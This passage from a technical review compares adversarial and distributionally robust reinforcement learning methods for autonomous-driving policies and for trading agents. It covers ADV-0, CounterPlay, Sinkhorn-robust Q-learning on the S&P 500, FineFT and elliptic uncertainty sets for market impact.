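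ADV-0 did not worsen performance in ordinary, replayed traffic, where its policies completed 74.2% of the route on average, compared with 69.2% for policies trained on replays. Relative to the replay-trained policies, it reduced crashes by 22% to 30% in all five kinds of traffic, including 24% in replayed traffic. The ADV-0 policies seem to have become better drivers in general, rather than mainly learning to resist attacks, because crashes under attack did not fall by a much larger share than ordinary crashes.

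These policies had plenty of room to improve, since they crashed in a fifth of ordinary scenes and had trained for about a million steps, compared with GigaFlow's trillion. The attacks may have helped largely by adding variety, because the policies had only a few hundred scenes to learn from. Tsipras and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training examples were scarce. The improvement seen here is therefore weak evidence of how adversarial traffic would affect the nominal performance of a well-trained policy.

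About half of the improvement came from CAT, the older kind of adversarial traffic. Averaged over the five tests, the crash rate was 32.0% after training on replays and 27.9% after training on CAT. Scoring attacks by the policy's whole return, with the traffic model unchanged, reduced it to 25.8%, and retraining the traffic model reduced it to 24.0%. More than half of that last reduction came from TD3. For the other five algorithms, retraining the traffic model lowered the crash rate by about one percentage point on average and increased training time by roughly 30%.

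The researchers also used ADV-0 to retrain two imitation models, PlanTF and SMART, but the benefit was less even. Crashes in replayed traffic fell by about a tenth, from 22.0% to 19.9% for PlanTF and from 25.5% to 23.0% for SMART, while crashes under attack fell by 21% to 30%. This looks more like specific resistance to attacks than a general improvement in driving. The comparison lacks a version retrained in ordinary traffic, so some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning itself.

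### Rare events in real recordings

Generated attacks may not resemble emergencies on real roads, so the researchers searched Waymo's recordings for four kinds of rare scene: less than 0.4 seconds to a collision, two vehicles crossing the same spot within a second of each other, violent braking or jerks, and unusual paths. The other vehicles either replayed their recorded movements or followed rules such as IDM.

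With rule-based traffic, ADV-0 policies had a near miss in 63% of scenes, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% for policies trained on replays. ADV-0 policies spent 34% of the time in situations where only braking harder than 6 metres per second squared would avoid a collision, compared with 45% for CAT and 70% for policies trained on replays. The results with replayed traffic were similar.

These results are encouraging, but they do not include crash rates. A near miss means dangerous proximity without a collision, so a policy can lower its near-miss rate by crashing instead. The low rates of emergency braking make it unlikely that this explains the whole difference. Training and testing also used the same simulator and the same source of recordings, so the study shows transfer to unfamiliar events and attacks but not to unfamiliar cities or sensors.

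### A check on a stronger policy

*DriveZero* tests perturbations on policies that already drive well. Its self-play policy averaged 93.11 over six closed-loop tests: three sets of nuPlan scenes, each run with replayed traffic and with IDM traffic. Three other versions added perturbations, an augmentation that *DriveZero* does not define, or both. The table averages the scores for the two kinds of traffic in each set of scenes.

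| Training | Val14 | Test14-hard | Test14-random | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 94.5 | 89.5 | 95.3 | 93.11 |
| Perturbations | 94.4 | 88.2 | 94.2 | 92.29 |
| Augmentation | 94.6 | 88.2 | 93.8 | 92.24 |
| Both | 94.8 | 87.8 | 94.6 | 92.40 |

The simulator used three perturbations, and only the last changed the traffic. It sometimes hid part of the recent history from the policy, added noise to the dynamics, or made a vehicle ahead brake to a stop at up to 10 metres per second squared. The braking was rare. Each vehicle close to the car's path at the start had a 3% chance of becoming a candidate, and each candidate had a 5% chance of braking at each step, with five steps a second. A candidate would usually brake within a few seconds, but most training drives probably had no candidate.

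The drop of 0.71 points with both changes could be chance. Each version appears to have had only one training run, the table uses the best checkpoint from each, and the report gives no spread between runs. If none of the changes had any effect, plain self-play would score highest of the four versions about a quarter of the time. On BehaviorBench, a different test, the methods that Wei and colleagues compared had standard deviations of up to 0.9 points across repeated runs. The largest drop, on Test14-hard, equals about five of its 272 scenes going from a perfect score to zero.

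The six tests also contained none of the artificial perturbations, so they could show whether perturbed training hurt performance in standard traffic, but not whether it gave the intended protection. At most, they show that it brought no visible benefit in standard traffic and may have done slight harm. *DriveZero* still used self-play and extensive domain randomisation to train the policy it deployed on real roads.

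### How plausible an attack should be

An attacker with no limits on how it lowers the policy's return will favour crashes that nobody could avoid, such as a lorry swerving into the car from the next lane. The policy gets the same penalty whatever it does in such a crash, so it learns nothing about how to respond. It may learn only to keep away from other vehicles or not to drive at all. An attacker that stays close to recorded driving produces fairer challenges, but may never produce rare events missing from the recordings.

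In ADV-0, always choosing the most damaging path produced worse policies than choosing among damaging paths with some randomness. ADV-0 suggests that an overly aggressive attacker overwhelms the policy early in training. Policies trained against attacks aimed only at causing collisions crashed in 27.0% of tests, compared with 24.0% when the attacks targeted the whole return. Attacks on the whole return also stall the car or force it off its route, so the policy trains on a wider range of problems.

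At the chosen temperature, policies trained from scratch with ADV-0 completed more of their routes, so the training did not make them overly cautious. The evidence from the retrained planners is less clear. Their planned speeds deviated further from a target of 10 metres per second, which the paper interprets as more cautious driving. But their plans also covered about 15% more distance, so some of the deviation could come from driving faster than the target.

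Retraining the traffic model pushed the attacks towards rarer events. The share of attacks with unusual paths rose from 14% to 25%, and the share with a critically short time to collision rose from 54% to 69%. The attacks also became somewhat less realistic than ordinary generated traffic, with an average realism penalty of 11.4 compared with 9.8 for randomly chosen paths.

The paper derives a guarantee from the attacker's closeness to recorded traffic:

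$$J(\pi,P_{\text{real}})\ \ge\ J(\pi,P_{\text{attack}})-\frac{\gamma\sqrt2}{1-\gamma}\,V_{\max}\sqrt{D}$$

Here $D$ is the average KL divergence between the attacker and the original traffic model, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. The proof assumes that the original model closely matches real traffic, so it does not cover emergencies that the model leaves out.

Even within that limit, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. The paper reports a KL drift of 0.27 after two million steps. At that drift, even with a discount factor as low as 0.9, the guarantee's last term is about $6.6\,V_{\max}$, which puts the guaranteed return below the worst possible return. A higher discount factor weakens the guarantee further. The case for ADV-0 therefore rests on its experiments.

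A realistic path can also cause an unavoidable crash, and ADV-0 has no check for this. One alternative is to score attacks by regret, the difference between the policy's return and the best return any policy could have achieved in the same scene. An unavoidable crash then scores close to zero. However, this method requires estimating the best achievable return.

### Retrying failures in a different style

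Wei and colleagues' method, CounterPlay, learns only from failures for which it has found a solution. It changes how the car itself drives and leaves the traffic as it is. It starts from the previous section's self-play policy with varied driving styles. That policy failed mostly by waiting too long.

During further self-play, the simulator saves its state every half second. When a car crashes, leaves the road or runs out of time, CounterPlay restarts from a state saved between half a second and six seconds before the failure. It chooses the state using the policy's own estimates of future reward. If the highest estimate in that period was 0.8 and the estimate at the failure was 0.2, it restarts from the latest saved state with an estimate of at least 0.5, the midpoint.

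From there, the same policy retries the task in five styles, from cautious to aggressive, while the other cars react. CounterPlay also reruns the original style for comparison. It accepts a retry only if the car completes its task and any other vehicle that crashes or leaves the road also did so in the rerun, at the same time or earlier. The retry must then succeed again with new random draws. About 41% of the searches found an acceptable retry, and 88% of those passed the second test. CounterPlay then trains the policy to drive this way in its normal style.

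Wei and colleagues compared a billion steps of this training with a billion more steps of ordinary self-play. The table groups BehaviorBench's interactive drives by their original outcome and shows how many in each group succeeded afterwards.

| Original outcome | Share of drives | Success after more self-play | Success after CounterPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 68.4% | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| Ran out of time | 23.1% | 4.9% | 45.9% |
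| At-fault collision | 3.8% | 30.0% | 38.9% |
| Other collision | 4.5% | 9.3% | 38.0% |

CounterPlay mainly fixed the policy's problem with waiting. It raised the policy's average score from 58.53 to 66.61, while more self-play raised it to 58.69. It kept slightly fewer of the drives that the policy had already completed, but ordinary driving improved overall. In the randomly chosen scenes, the success rate works out at about 89% after CounterPlay, compared with 78% after more self-play.

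The training traffic consisted of copies of the policy, so the tests with IDM, SMART and replayed humans measure transfer to unfamiliar drivers. CounterPlay's lead over additional self-play was largest in those tests, at 9 to 10 points, and smallest among cautious cars controlled by the original policy, at 5.7. Training with earlier versions of the policy driving some of the other cars gave a score of 58.68, no better than ordinary self-play. This varies the traffic only mildly, but the result suggests that training against unfamiliar opponents does not necessarily stop a policy from hesitating.

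Much of CounterPlay's higher score comes from driving more assertively. Training the policy only to imitate its own aggressive style raised the score to 65.44, achieving about 85% of CounterPlay's gain over more self-play, but at-fault collisions rose from the original 3.75% of drives to 4.46%. CounterPlay reduced them to 2.57%, and more self-play reduced them further, to 2.17%. Leaving out the second test of each retry raised CounterPlay's rate to 3.1%, so some first successes were probably due to luck.

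CounterPlay can revisit only failures that occur among copies of the policy. If no copy brakes violently without warning, CounterPlay cannot replay that situation, whereas an attacker can create it. Adversarial traffic suits a policy that crashes too often, as ADV-0's did before training, but it could make a policy that already waits too long even more hesitant.

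## Stock portfolios trained in a market simulator

A real market has only one price history, which is very little data for reinforcement learning, so researchers often train trading agents in a simulator fitted to past prices. Unlike a robot, which designers can measure more carefully to narrow the sim-to-real gap, a future market can't be measured. In *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning*, Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025) trained agents against a worst case over the next day's returns, then tested them on real prices. The study first appeared in May 2025, and its 2026 revision includes prices up to June 2026.

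### Returns, volatility and drawdown

Lu and colleagues report log returns. A log return is the natural logarithm of a portfolio's growth factor, so a log return of 12.3% a year is ordinary growth of 13.1% a year. Log returns add up over time, so five such years give a total log return of 61.5%, and the portfolio grows by a factor of $e^{0.615}=1.85$.

Volatility is the standard deviation of the returns, scaled to a year. The Sharpe ratio is the return above the interest on cash, divided by the volatility. If cash earns 2.4%, a portfolio with a return of 12.3% and a volatility of 17% has a Sharpe ratio of about $(12.3-2.4)/17=0.58$. Moving half of the portfolio into cash roughly halves both the extra return and the volatility, so the ratio barely changes.

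A drawdown is a fall from an earlier peak, and the maximum drawdown is the largest one in the period. If a portfolio goes from 100 to 120, drops to 90 and then climbs to 130, its maximum drawdown is 25%.

### The Sinkhorn uncertainty set

For each day, the simulator gives a probability distribution $\hat P$ over the next return. The uncertainty set contains every distribution $P$ within a Sinkhorn distance $\epsilon$ of it, where $\epsilon$ is the radius. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan $m$ for turning $\hat P$ into $P$:

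$$W_\delta(\hat P,P)=\min_m\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim m}|x-y|+\delta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(m\,\|\,\hat P\otimes\nu\big)\Big\}$$

The first term is the amount of probability the plan moves multiplied by the distance moved. If it were the only term, a radius of 0.002 would let an adversary lower every daily return by 0.2 percentage points, or lower the return on one day in 100 by 20 points and leave the rest unchanged. RAPO's KL budget allows neither change unless the simulator already produces such returns.

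The second term makes the worst case easier to compute and keeps it smooth. The term compares the plan with one that draws the new return from a fixed distribution $\nu$, whatever the simulated return was. In the S&P 500 test, $\nu$ is a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, fitted to past daily returns and cut off at a fall or rise of 95%. Raising $\delta$ pulls the worst case towards $\nu$. A larger $\delta$ also uses up more of the radius $\epsilon$, so a designer may have to raise $\epsilon$ too, or no distribution will be close enough to belong to the set.

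### How the learning target changes

The ordinary agent is a deep Q-network. After each simulated day it moves its estimate for the action it took towards a target, the day's reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The robust agent asks what that total would have been for many other returns $Y$ drawn from $\nu$. If $F(Y)$ is the total for return $Y$, and $x'$ is the return that the simulator actually produced, the new target is

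$$\max_{\lambda>0}\left\{-\lambda\epsilon-\lambda\delta\log\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\nu}\left[\exp\left(-\frac{F(Y)}{\lambda\delta}-\frac{|x'-Y|}{\delta}\right)\right]\right\}$$

Candidates with a low total get more weight, and candidates far from $x'$ get less. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty for distance, and the algorithm finds its best value by a short numerical search. The method needs a way to calculate the reward for returns that never happened, which is easy in trading because the profit on a known position follows from the price.

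When daily returns are small, the effect is roughly a penalty proportional to the size of the position. An agent with a share $a$ of its money in the index expects to earn $a\mu$, where $\mu$ is the simulator's average return. Without the second term of the distance, the worst case is $a\mu-|a|\epsilon$. At a radius of $\epsilon=0.002$, the penalty lowers the expected return on full investment by up to 0.2 percentage points a day, and figures from one trained agent imply a reduction of nearly that much. The simulated index gains only about 0.04 points on an average day, so the agent should invest everything only when it predicts an unusually good day. Lu and colleagues examined this agent on seven simulated days. It invested fully after all four market moves of more than 3%, in either direction, and took a smaller position after the other three.

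The same figures imply a charge about four times as large for a fully short position, which gains when the index falls. The set allows the index to rise by up to 95% in a day, and a 95% rise would nearly wipe out such a portfolio.

### A gambling game

The first experiment is a game simple enough for the researchers to know the true odds. The agent sees a number between 0 and 1 and either bets that the next number will be higher or lower, or sits out. It wins or loses the difference between the two numbers, and each bet shifts the odds somewhat against it. The agent gets five sample numbers, fits a distribution to them, trains in the fitted game, and then plays the true one. Lu and colleagues repeated this with 100 sets of samples and also multiplied the losses by 5 or 10. The table compares average rewards per step at a radius of 0.1, along with the 5th percentile of the 100 games.

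| Losses multiplied by | Ordinary, mean | Robust, mean | Ordinary, 5th percentile | Robust, 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.076 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.047 | −0.110 | 0.015 |
| 10 | −0.009 | 0.031 | −0.257 | 0.009 |

Robust training lowers the reward, even in the bad games, when losses and gains count equally, but it raises the mean reward by almost half when losses count five times as much as gains. In the second case the ordinary agent still has the higher median reward, at 0.062 against 0.049, so the robust agent's higher mean comes from avoiding a minority of very bad games in which the five samples were misleading.

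In the fitted game, with losses counting five times, the ordinary agent averaged a reward of 0.077 and the robust agent 0.058. Robust training reduced the reward by a quarter in the conditions the agent trained for. But in the true game, the ordinary agent's reward fell by more than half, and the robust agent's fell by about a fifth.

The radius matters as much as the decision to train robustly. With a radius of 0.05, the robust agent's mean was 0.031, no better than the ordinary agent's, and with a radius of 0.2 it was 0.027. None of the 100 games at that larger radius ended with a loss, probably because the agent often sat out.

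### The S&P 500 test

In the second experiment, the agent decides each day how much of its portfolio to hold in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The position ranges from fully short to fully invested, in steps of 25%, and the rest of the portfolio earns interest. The agent sees the last 60 daily returns and its current position. It pays 0.05% of the value it trades, and its orders do not move the price.

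The simulator is a neural network trained on the index's history. Lu and colleagues trained every type of agent five times from different random starting points, or seeds, and the ordinary and robust versions differed only in their learning target. The researchers then tested the agents on 1,000 new simulated price paths and on the real index from 2021 to 2025. The table gives averages over the five seeds, and returns are per year.

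| Strategy | Radius | $\delta$ | Simulated return | Real return | Real maximum drawdown | Real Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | – | – | 10.1% | 12.3% | 25.4% | 0.585 |
| Ordinary | – | – | 23.1% | 7.9% | 17.7% | 0.367 |
| Robust | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 16.7% | 7.9% | 11.7% | 0.507 |
| Robust | 0.003 | 0.00005 | 13.8% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 0.516 |
| Robust | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 19.1% | 6.5% | 15.0% | 0.362 |
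| Robust | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 13.1% | 6.2% | 11.4% | 0.414 |
| Robust | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 15.4% | 6.7% | 11.8% | 0.444 |

The ordinary agent earned more than twice the index's return in the simulator but only about two-thirds of the index's return in the real market. It had evidently learned to exploit patterns that existed only in the simulator. The robust agents earned 4 to 10 percentage points less than the ordinary agent in the simulator. In the real market, they earned the same as the ordinary agent or up to 1.7 points less, and their drawdowns were smaller. Four of the five also had a better Sharpe ratio than the ordinary agent. No robust agent matched the index on either return or Sharpe ratio.

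### Whether more cash would have done as well

An investor could also have reduced the risk by holding less of the index and more cash. The table compares each of three agents with a fixed mix of index and cash that has the same volatility. It assumes regular rebalancing, interest of 2.4% and no trading costs, and the mixes' drawdowns are approximate.

| Agent | Volatility | Agent's return | Return of the mix | Agent's drawdown | Drawdown of the mix |
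|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.6% | 7.9% | 11.1% | 17.7% | 22% |
| Robust, 0.002 and 0.00005 | 10.9% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 11.7% | 16% |
| Robust, 0.003 and 0.00005 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 7.8% | 10.8% | 13% |

For the same volatility, the mix earned more than any of the three agents. The agents had smaller drawdowns, so an investor who cares mostly about the largest loss might compare returns at equal drawdown instead. A mix with 46% in the index would have had a drawdown of about 11.7% and a return of about 7.3%. The first robust agent in the table beat that return by about half a percentage point. The other four robust agents earned less than a mix with the same drawdown, so combining the index with cash, which requires no training, would have done as well or better in most cases.

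Lu and colleagues attribute the shortfall against the index to the simulator, whose average return was about a fifth too low. Agents trained in it invested too little for the real market, and robust training made them even more cautious. Investing too little probably explains most of the robust agents' shortfall but not the ordinary agent's. If volatility fairly reflects how much an agent invested, the ordinary agent lost 1.2 points a year by taking less risk than the index and another 3.2 by investing on the wrong days. The robust agent with the best Sharpe ratio lost 4.5 points through low risk and only 1.0 through bad timing. Robust training seems to have worked mainly by making the agent bet less on forecasts that turned out to be poor.

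### Five stocks and a reversed ranking

In the third experiment, the agent can no longer hold cash. It divides its whole portfolio among Ford, Johnson & Johnson, JPMorgan Chase, Coca-Cola and Walmart, and cannot bet against any of them. Deep Q-learning needs a finite list of actions to compare, so Lu and colleagues switched to TD3, an algorithm that trains a separate network to choose the portfolio weights, and gave it the same kind of robust target. They fitted the simulator to prices from 1991 to June 2021 and tested the agent on the following five years. One benchmark rebalances daily to keep equal amounts in the five stocks, and the other buys equal amounts and never rebalances.

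| Strategy | Radius | $\delta$ | Simulated return | Real return | Real maximum drawdown | Real Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | – | – | 9.6% | 14.6% | 23.5% | 0.796 |
| Buy and hold | – | – | 11.1% | 13.3% | 25.6% | 0.725 |
| Ordinary | – | – | 19.2% | 6.6% | 23.4% | 0.231 |
| Robust | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 23.0% | 6.1% | 28.6% | 0.209 |
| Robust | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 23.3% | 5.1% | 27.9% | 0.161 |
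| Robust | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 11.3% | 11.3% | 25.5% | 0.558 |
| Robust | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 10.5% | 12.4% | 24.8% | 0.637 |
| Robust | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 9.9% | 12.4% | 26.0% | 0.638 |
| Robust | 0.04 | 0.001 | 9.8% | 11.5% | 26.6% | 0.587 |

The small-radius agents had the best returns in the simulator and the worst in the real market. The large-radius agents did little better than the benchmarks in the simulator but earned about twice as much as the small-radius agents in the real market.

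The penalty on position size helps explain the large-radius results. With several stocks, the simplified penalty becomes $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert$, where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It equals $\epsilon$ when everything is in one stock and falls to its minimum, $0.45\,\epsilon$, when five stocks are held equally. As the radius grows, the best portfolio therefore moves towards equal weights, whatever the simulator predicts. In the median run, the best robust agent always held all five stocks in fairly even amounts, while the ordinary agent often put most of its money in one. Equal weighting earned 2.2 points a year more than that robust agent, with a better Sharpe ratio and a smaller drawdown.

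In both markets, a larger radius pushes the agent towards a default portfolio, which is cash in the index test and equal weights here. The effect of this caution on returns depends on how well the default performs. Cash earned much less than the index, so caution lowered returns in the first test. In the second, equal weights were a good investment.

The small-radius agents beat the ordinary agent in the simulator, although robust training is not expected to improve performance there. The modified target may have stabilised learning and so made the agents better at exploiting the simulator's faults.

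### Why simulation cannot choose the radius

A designer who chose the radius with the best simulated return would pick 0.002, which had the lowest real return in the table. Testing on unseen simulated paths does not help, because they come from the same simulator and contain the same false patterns. An agent can earn a high simulated return from patterns that also exist in the real market or from patterns that exist only in the simulator, and the return does not show which.

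Choosing the radius with the lowest simulated return would not work either, because in the S&P 500 test the robust agent with the lowest simulated return also had the lowest real return. The agent with the highest simulated Sharpe ratio, 2.04, had the lowest real one, but the order of the other agents' Sharpe ratios was not simply reversed.

The comparison also changes two settings at once, because the agents with a large radius had a larger $\delta$. A large $\delta$ ties the worst case to the average behaviour of past returns and may by itself weaken the simulator's false patterns. Among the three agents with a $\delta$ of 0.0005, a larger radius still lowered the simulated return and raised the real one or left it unchanged, but the changes were much smaller. Lu and colleagues chose both settings by trial and error and have no principled way to set them. They conclude that this choice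 matters more than any other in the two portfolio experiments.

Each test also has only one real price history. The spread across the five seeds measures luck in training, but all five agents trade through the same years. A Sharpe ratio measured over five years has a standard error of about 0.45. Strategies that hold the same stocks tend to rise and fall together, so the difference between their Sharpe ratios has a somewhat smaller standard error, but the gap between 0.516 and 0.367 in the index test could easily be chance. The lower volatility of the robust agents is much better established. The two tests are also not independent, since both cover American shares over nearly the same years.

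### Adversarial synthetic data

Researchers can choose settings using held-back real prices instead of the simulator. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, set aside 2018 to 2020 for validation and tested on 2021 to 2024. They traded nine exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that investors buy and sell like shares. The funds follow American share indices, currencies and commodities such as gold and natural gas. Each day the agent bets on a rise, bets on a fall or stays out.

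A neural network generates artificial prices from earlier prices and 46 economic indicators, such as interest rates. An adversary creates the worst case by changing the indicators, within a limit, so that the trading agent loses money, and the network then generates prices from the changed indicators. The agent does not see these changes. Its belief network estimates the hidden state of the market from recent observations, so its policy is partly adaptive. To keep training stable, the agent and the adversary each train against an average of the other's past strategies instead of only the latest one.

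Xia and colleagues also tested versions without the generator, the adversary or both. The table averages their results over the nine funds.

| Strategy | Return per year | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | −0.2% | 35.7% |
| Ordinary deep Q-network | 9.7% | 25.5% |
| Belief network only | 10.4% | 23.2% |
| Belief network and adversary, no generator | 8.9% | 20.6% |
| Belief network and generator, random changes | 12.0% | 23.3% |
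| Full method | 16.5% | 17.8% |

Without the generator, the adversary adds noise directly to what the agent observes. This reduced both the drawdown and the return, as in the older trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance. On the gold fund, this version earned 1.4% a year with a drawdown of only 2.8%, so it almost certainly did not trade on most days. The generator with random changes, a form of domain randomisation, raised the return by 1.6 points but did not reduce the drawdown. Together, the adversary and the generator raised the return by 6.1 points, much more than the sum of their separate effects. An adversary may be more useful when it must act through plausible economic changes, because the agent can then learn a response that also works in real markets.

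The full method had the highest return on seven of the nine funds and the smallest drawdown on five. On the S&P 500 fund it earned 12.3% a year with a drawdown of 12.0%, against 7.7% and 25.4% for buying and holding. None of Lu and colleagues' agents did as well against the index, but the two studies are hard to compare because Xia and colleagues report simple returns, do not subtract interest in their Sharpe ratios, and give a much lower return for the index over an overlapping period. Their statistical tests, which use the nine funds as the sample, favour the full method over every rival. Three of those funds hold American shares and tend to move together, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from nine separate markets.

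### Detecting an unfamiliar market

Another response is to trade normally in familiar conditions and stop when the market looks new. *FineFT* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) applied this to cryptocurrency futures, which let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money. It used fivefold leverage, so a trader who bet on a rise loses 5% of the stake if the price falls 1%, and all of it if the price falls 20%.

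FineFT trains a group of Q-networks together. Each piece of experience mainly updates the network that already predicts it best, so the networks specialise in different conditions, such as sudden rises or quiet periods. Qin and colleagues then divide the validation prices into five kinds of market, from falling to rising, and keep the most profitable network for each. They also train a variational autoencoder for each kind, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder reconstructs familiar market states well and unfamiliar ones badly.

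During trading, these autoencoders score the most recent market states. If one kind of market fits well enough, its network trades; otherwise, a simple hand-written rule takes over. The rule opens no new positions and closes the current one only if that trade has fallen more than 5% from its peak. GRAM similarly used an uncertainty estimate to switch a walking robot into a cautious mode, but that mode was learned.

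The agents trained on data from 2022 and traded in the second half of 2023. For each coin, the table compares FineFT's total return over those six months with the highest return among 12 rival methods.

| Coin | FineFT return | FineFT drawdown | Best rival's return | Best rival's drawdown | Ordinary deep Q-network's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB | 83.7% | 15.5% | 86.7% | 34.9% | −55.9% |
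| Bitcoin | 76.9% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 42.6% | −82.1% |
| Polkadot | 18.4% | 21.9% | 220.4% | 32.4% | −64.9% |
| Ether | 39.1% | 17.0% | 48.7% | 48.3% | −73.2% |

FineFT was the only method that made money on all four coins. The highest-earning rival was a different method on most coins, and nobody could have known in advance which one to use. FineFT also had smaller drawdowns than every rival that made a profit. One rival, RAQR, had even smaller drawdowns on Polkadot and Ether, but it took almost no risk and lost about 5% on each. Qin and colleagues used FineFT's training settings for the rivals where these applied, though the settings may not have suited them.

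The hand-written rule controlled trading for most of the test, and its share grew as the prices got further in time from the training data. FineFT's good results therefore come from trading selectively and otherwise doing little. On Bitcoin, a version without the rule beat each individual network in the group but earned less than the full method, so the detection helped there. The rule's growing share also suggests that the system will eventually stop trading unless it is regularly retrained.

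An autoencoder can detect when the market's recent behaviour looks new, but not when a familiar pattern starts leading to a different result, because its input contains only the pattern. The ordinary agent's losses from bad timing in the S&P 500 test may have come from such changes, on days that looked normal but did not lead to the returns the simulator had predicted. Robust training allows for these changes because its worst case alters the next return but not the observation. However, this protection has a cost every day, even when the market has not changed.

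## Trading when the agent's own orders move the price

Lu and colleagues assumed that their agents' orders did not affect prices. That is reasonable for a small investor, but a large order pushes the price against the trader who places it, an effect known as market impact. An agent trained on recorded prices never experiences this effect, because those prices don't respond to its orders. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, used robust training to prepare agents for market impact, with an uncertainty set that reflects the direction in which orders push prices.

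### What a large order costs

An exchange's order book lists the prices at which traders have offered to buy or sell shares, and the number of shares at each price. A buyer who wants shares immediately takes the cheapest offers to sell first. Ma and Huang give an example from Amazon's order book on 21 June 2012.

| Price | Shares on offer | Order for 100 takes | Order for 1,000 takes |
|---|---|---|---|
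| $223.95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $223.99 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| $224.00 | 220 | 0 | 220 |
| $224.25 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| $224.40 | 547 | 0 | 480 |
| Average price paid | | $223.95 | $224.21 |

The larger order costs 26 cents more per share, or about 0.12%. The five levels hold only 1,067 shares, so a slightly larger order would use them all up.

Traders usually split a large order into many small ones, but the price still moves. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, measured this for every heavily traded stock on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. The average price move grew with the square root of the amount traded:

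$$I=c\,\sigma\sqrt{Q/V}$$

Here $Q$ is the size of the whole order, $V$ the stock's daily trading volume, $\sigma$ its daily volatility and $c$ a constant that averaged 0.84. If volatility is 2% and $c$ is 0.8, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 0.16%. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far, so the total cost is about eight times as high. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) found the same pattern in Apple shares over 178 trading days.

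Part of the price impact disappears once the order is complete. The rest lasts longer, because other traders take a large trade as a sign that whoever made it knows something they don't.

### Recorded prices cannot respond

*How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) warns that an agent trained on recorded prices may learn to exploit patterns that would not exist if the market responded to its orders. Suppose a recorded price dips for one minute. In the replay, the agent can spend $100 million at the lowest price, but in a real market its first few orders would have ended the dip. Replayed cars in driving tests cannot react either, but that tends to make the test harder, whereas replayed prices make trading look easier.

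A designer could instead fill a simulated market with artificial traders that respond to the agent, but Balch and colleagues note that it is hard to know whether such a market is realistic. In the simulations in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025), the price partly recovered after a large sale, but recovered less if some of the other traders were following a selling strategy of their own. The price impact an agent learns to expect therefore depends on which traders the designer includes.

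Another option is to keep the recorded prices and use a formula to charge the agent for its price impact. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (Abbade and Costa, 2026) tested this with about 100 large American stocks. One agent traded 19% of its portfolio a day under a flat fee of 0.1% and 1% under the impact formula, while its total return in the test fell from 22% to 18%. Among agents with tuned settings, the same change lowered one agent's return from 34% to 25% and raised another's from 24% to 30%. However, Abbade and Costa seem to have tested each agent under the cost rule it trained with, so these results do not show how an agent trained with a flat fee would perform when its orders really move prices.

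### Falls that a purchase would not cause

Ma and Huang train the agent on recorded prices, which its orders do not move, and rely on a worst case to prepare it for price impact. Their uncertainty set covers only the agent's trading price, which can take one of a few levels around the recorded price. In the table's invented example with five levels, the first row shows probabilities from the recorded data, and the other two rows show possible disturbances.

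| Next price | 98 | 99 | 100 | 101 | 102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Upward shift | 10% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% |
| Downward shift | 15% | 25% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

The upward shift raises the average price by 0.15 and the downward shift lowers it by 0.15. If the agent is buying, its order could cause the first but not the second. A symmetric uncertainty set must include both or neither, because it limits only the total size of the changes in probability, which is 0.2 for both. A set of radius 0.2 also allows the whole 10% at 102 to move to 98, which lowers the average price by 0.4.

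An implausible case harms robust training only if it is the worst one in the set. Suppose the set is symmetric, so that the agent's purchases can either raise or lower the price. An agent that still has to buy more shares loses most from a rise, so the falls don't affect its training. But an agent that has just bought loses most from a fall. Robust training then teaches it that its own purchases might lower the price, so it may trade too little. Adversarial traffic causes a similar problem when it includes crashes that no driver could avoid.

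### The elliptic set

One way to draw an ellipse is to loop a string around two pins and pull it tight with a pencil. The distances from any point on the curve to the two pins always add up to the same length. Ma and Huang apply this idea to changes in probability:

$$\mathcal U=\Big\{u:\ \|u-u_1\|+\|u-u_2\|\le\beta,\ \ \textstyle\sum_j u_j=0\Big\}$$

Here $u$ lists the change in the probability of each price, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the pins, and $\beta$ limits the sum of the distances. The changes must add up to zero so that the probabilities still add up to one. If both pins are at zero, the set is symmetric again.

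In the example, when the agent buys, a designer could put one pin at no change and the other at the upward shift, so that the pins are 0.2 apart. With $\beta=0.2$, the average price can rise by up to 0.15 and cannot fall. With $\beta=0.3$, it can rise by up to 0.25 and fall by up to 0.1. This larger elliptic set still includes some implausible falls, but they are much smaller than the largest fall in the symmetric set, which is 0.4. When the agent sells, the second pin moves to the downward shift.

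The worst case enters training as an extra term in the usual update of the value estimate:

$$v(s)\leftarrow v(s)+\eta\big[r+\gamma v(s')-v(s)\big]+\eta\gamma\sum_j u^*_j v_j$$

The bracket is the ordinary update, with learning rate $\eta$. In the last term, $v_j$ is the value of the next state if the price is at level $j$, and $u^*$ is the member of the set that minimises the sum.

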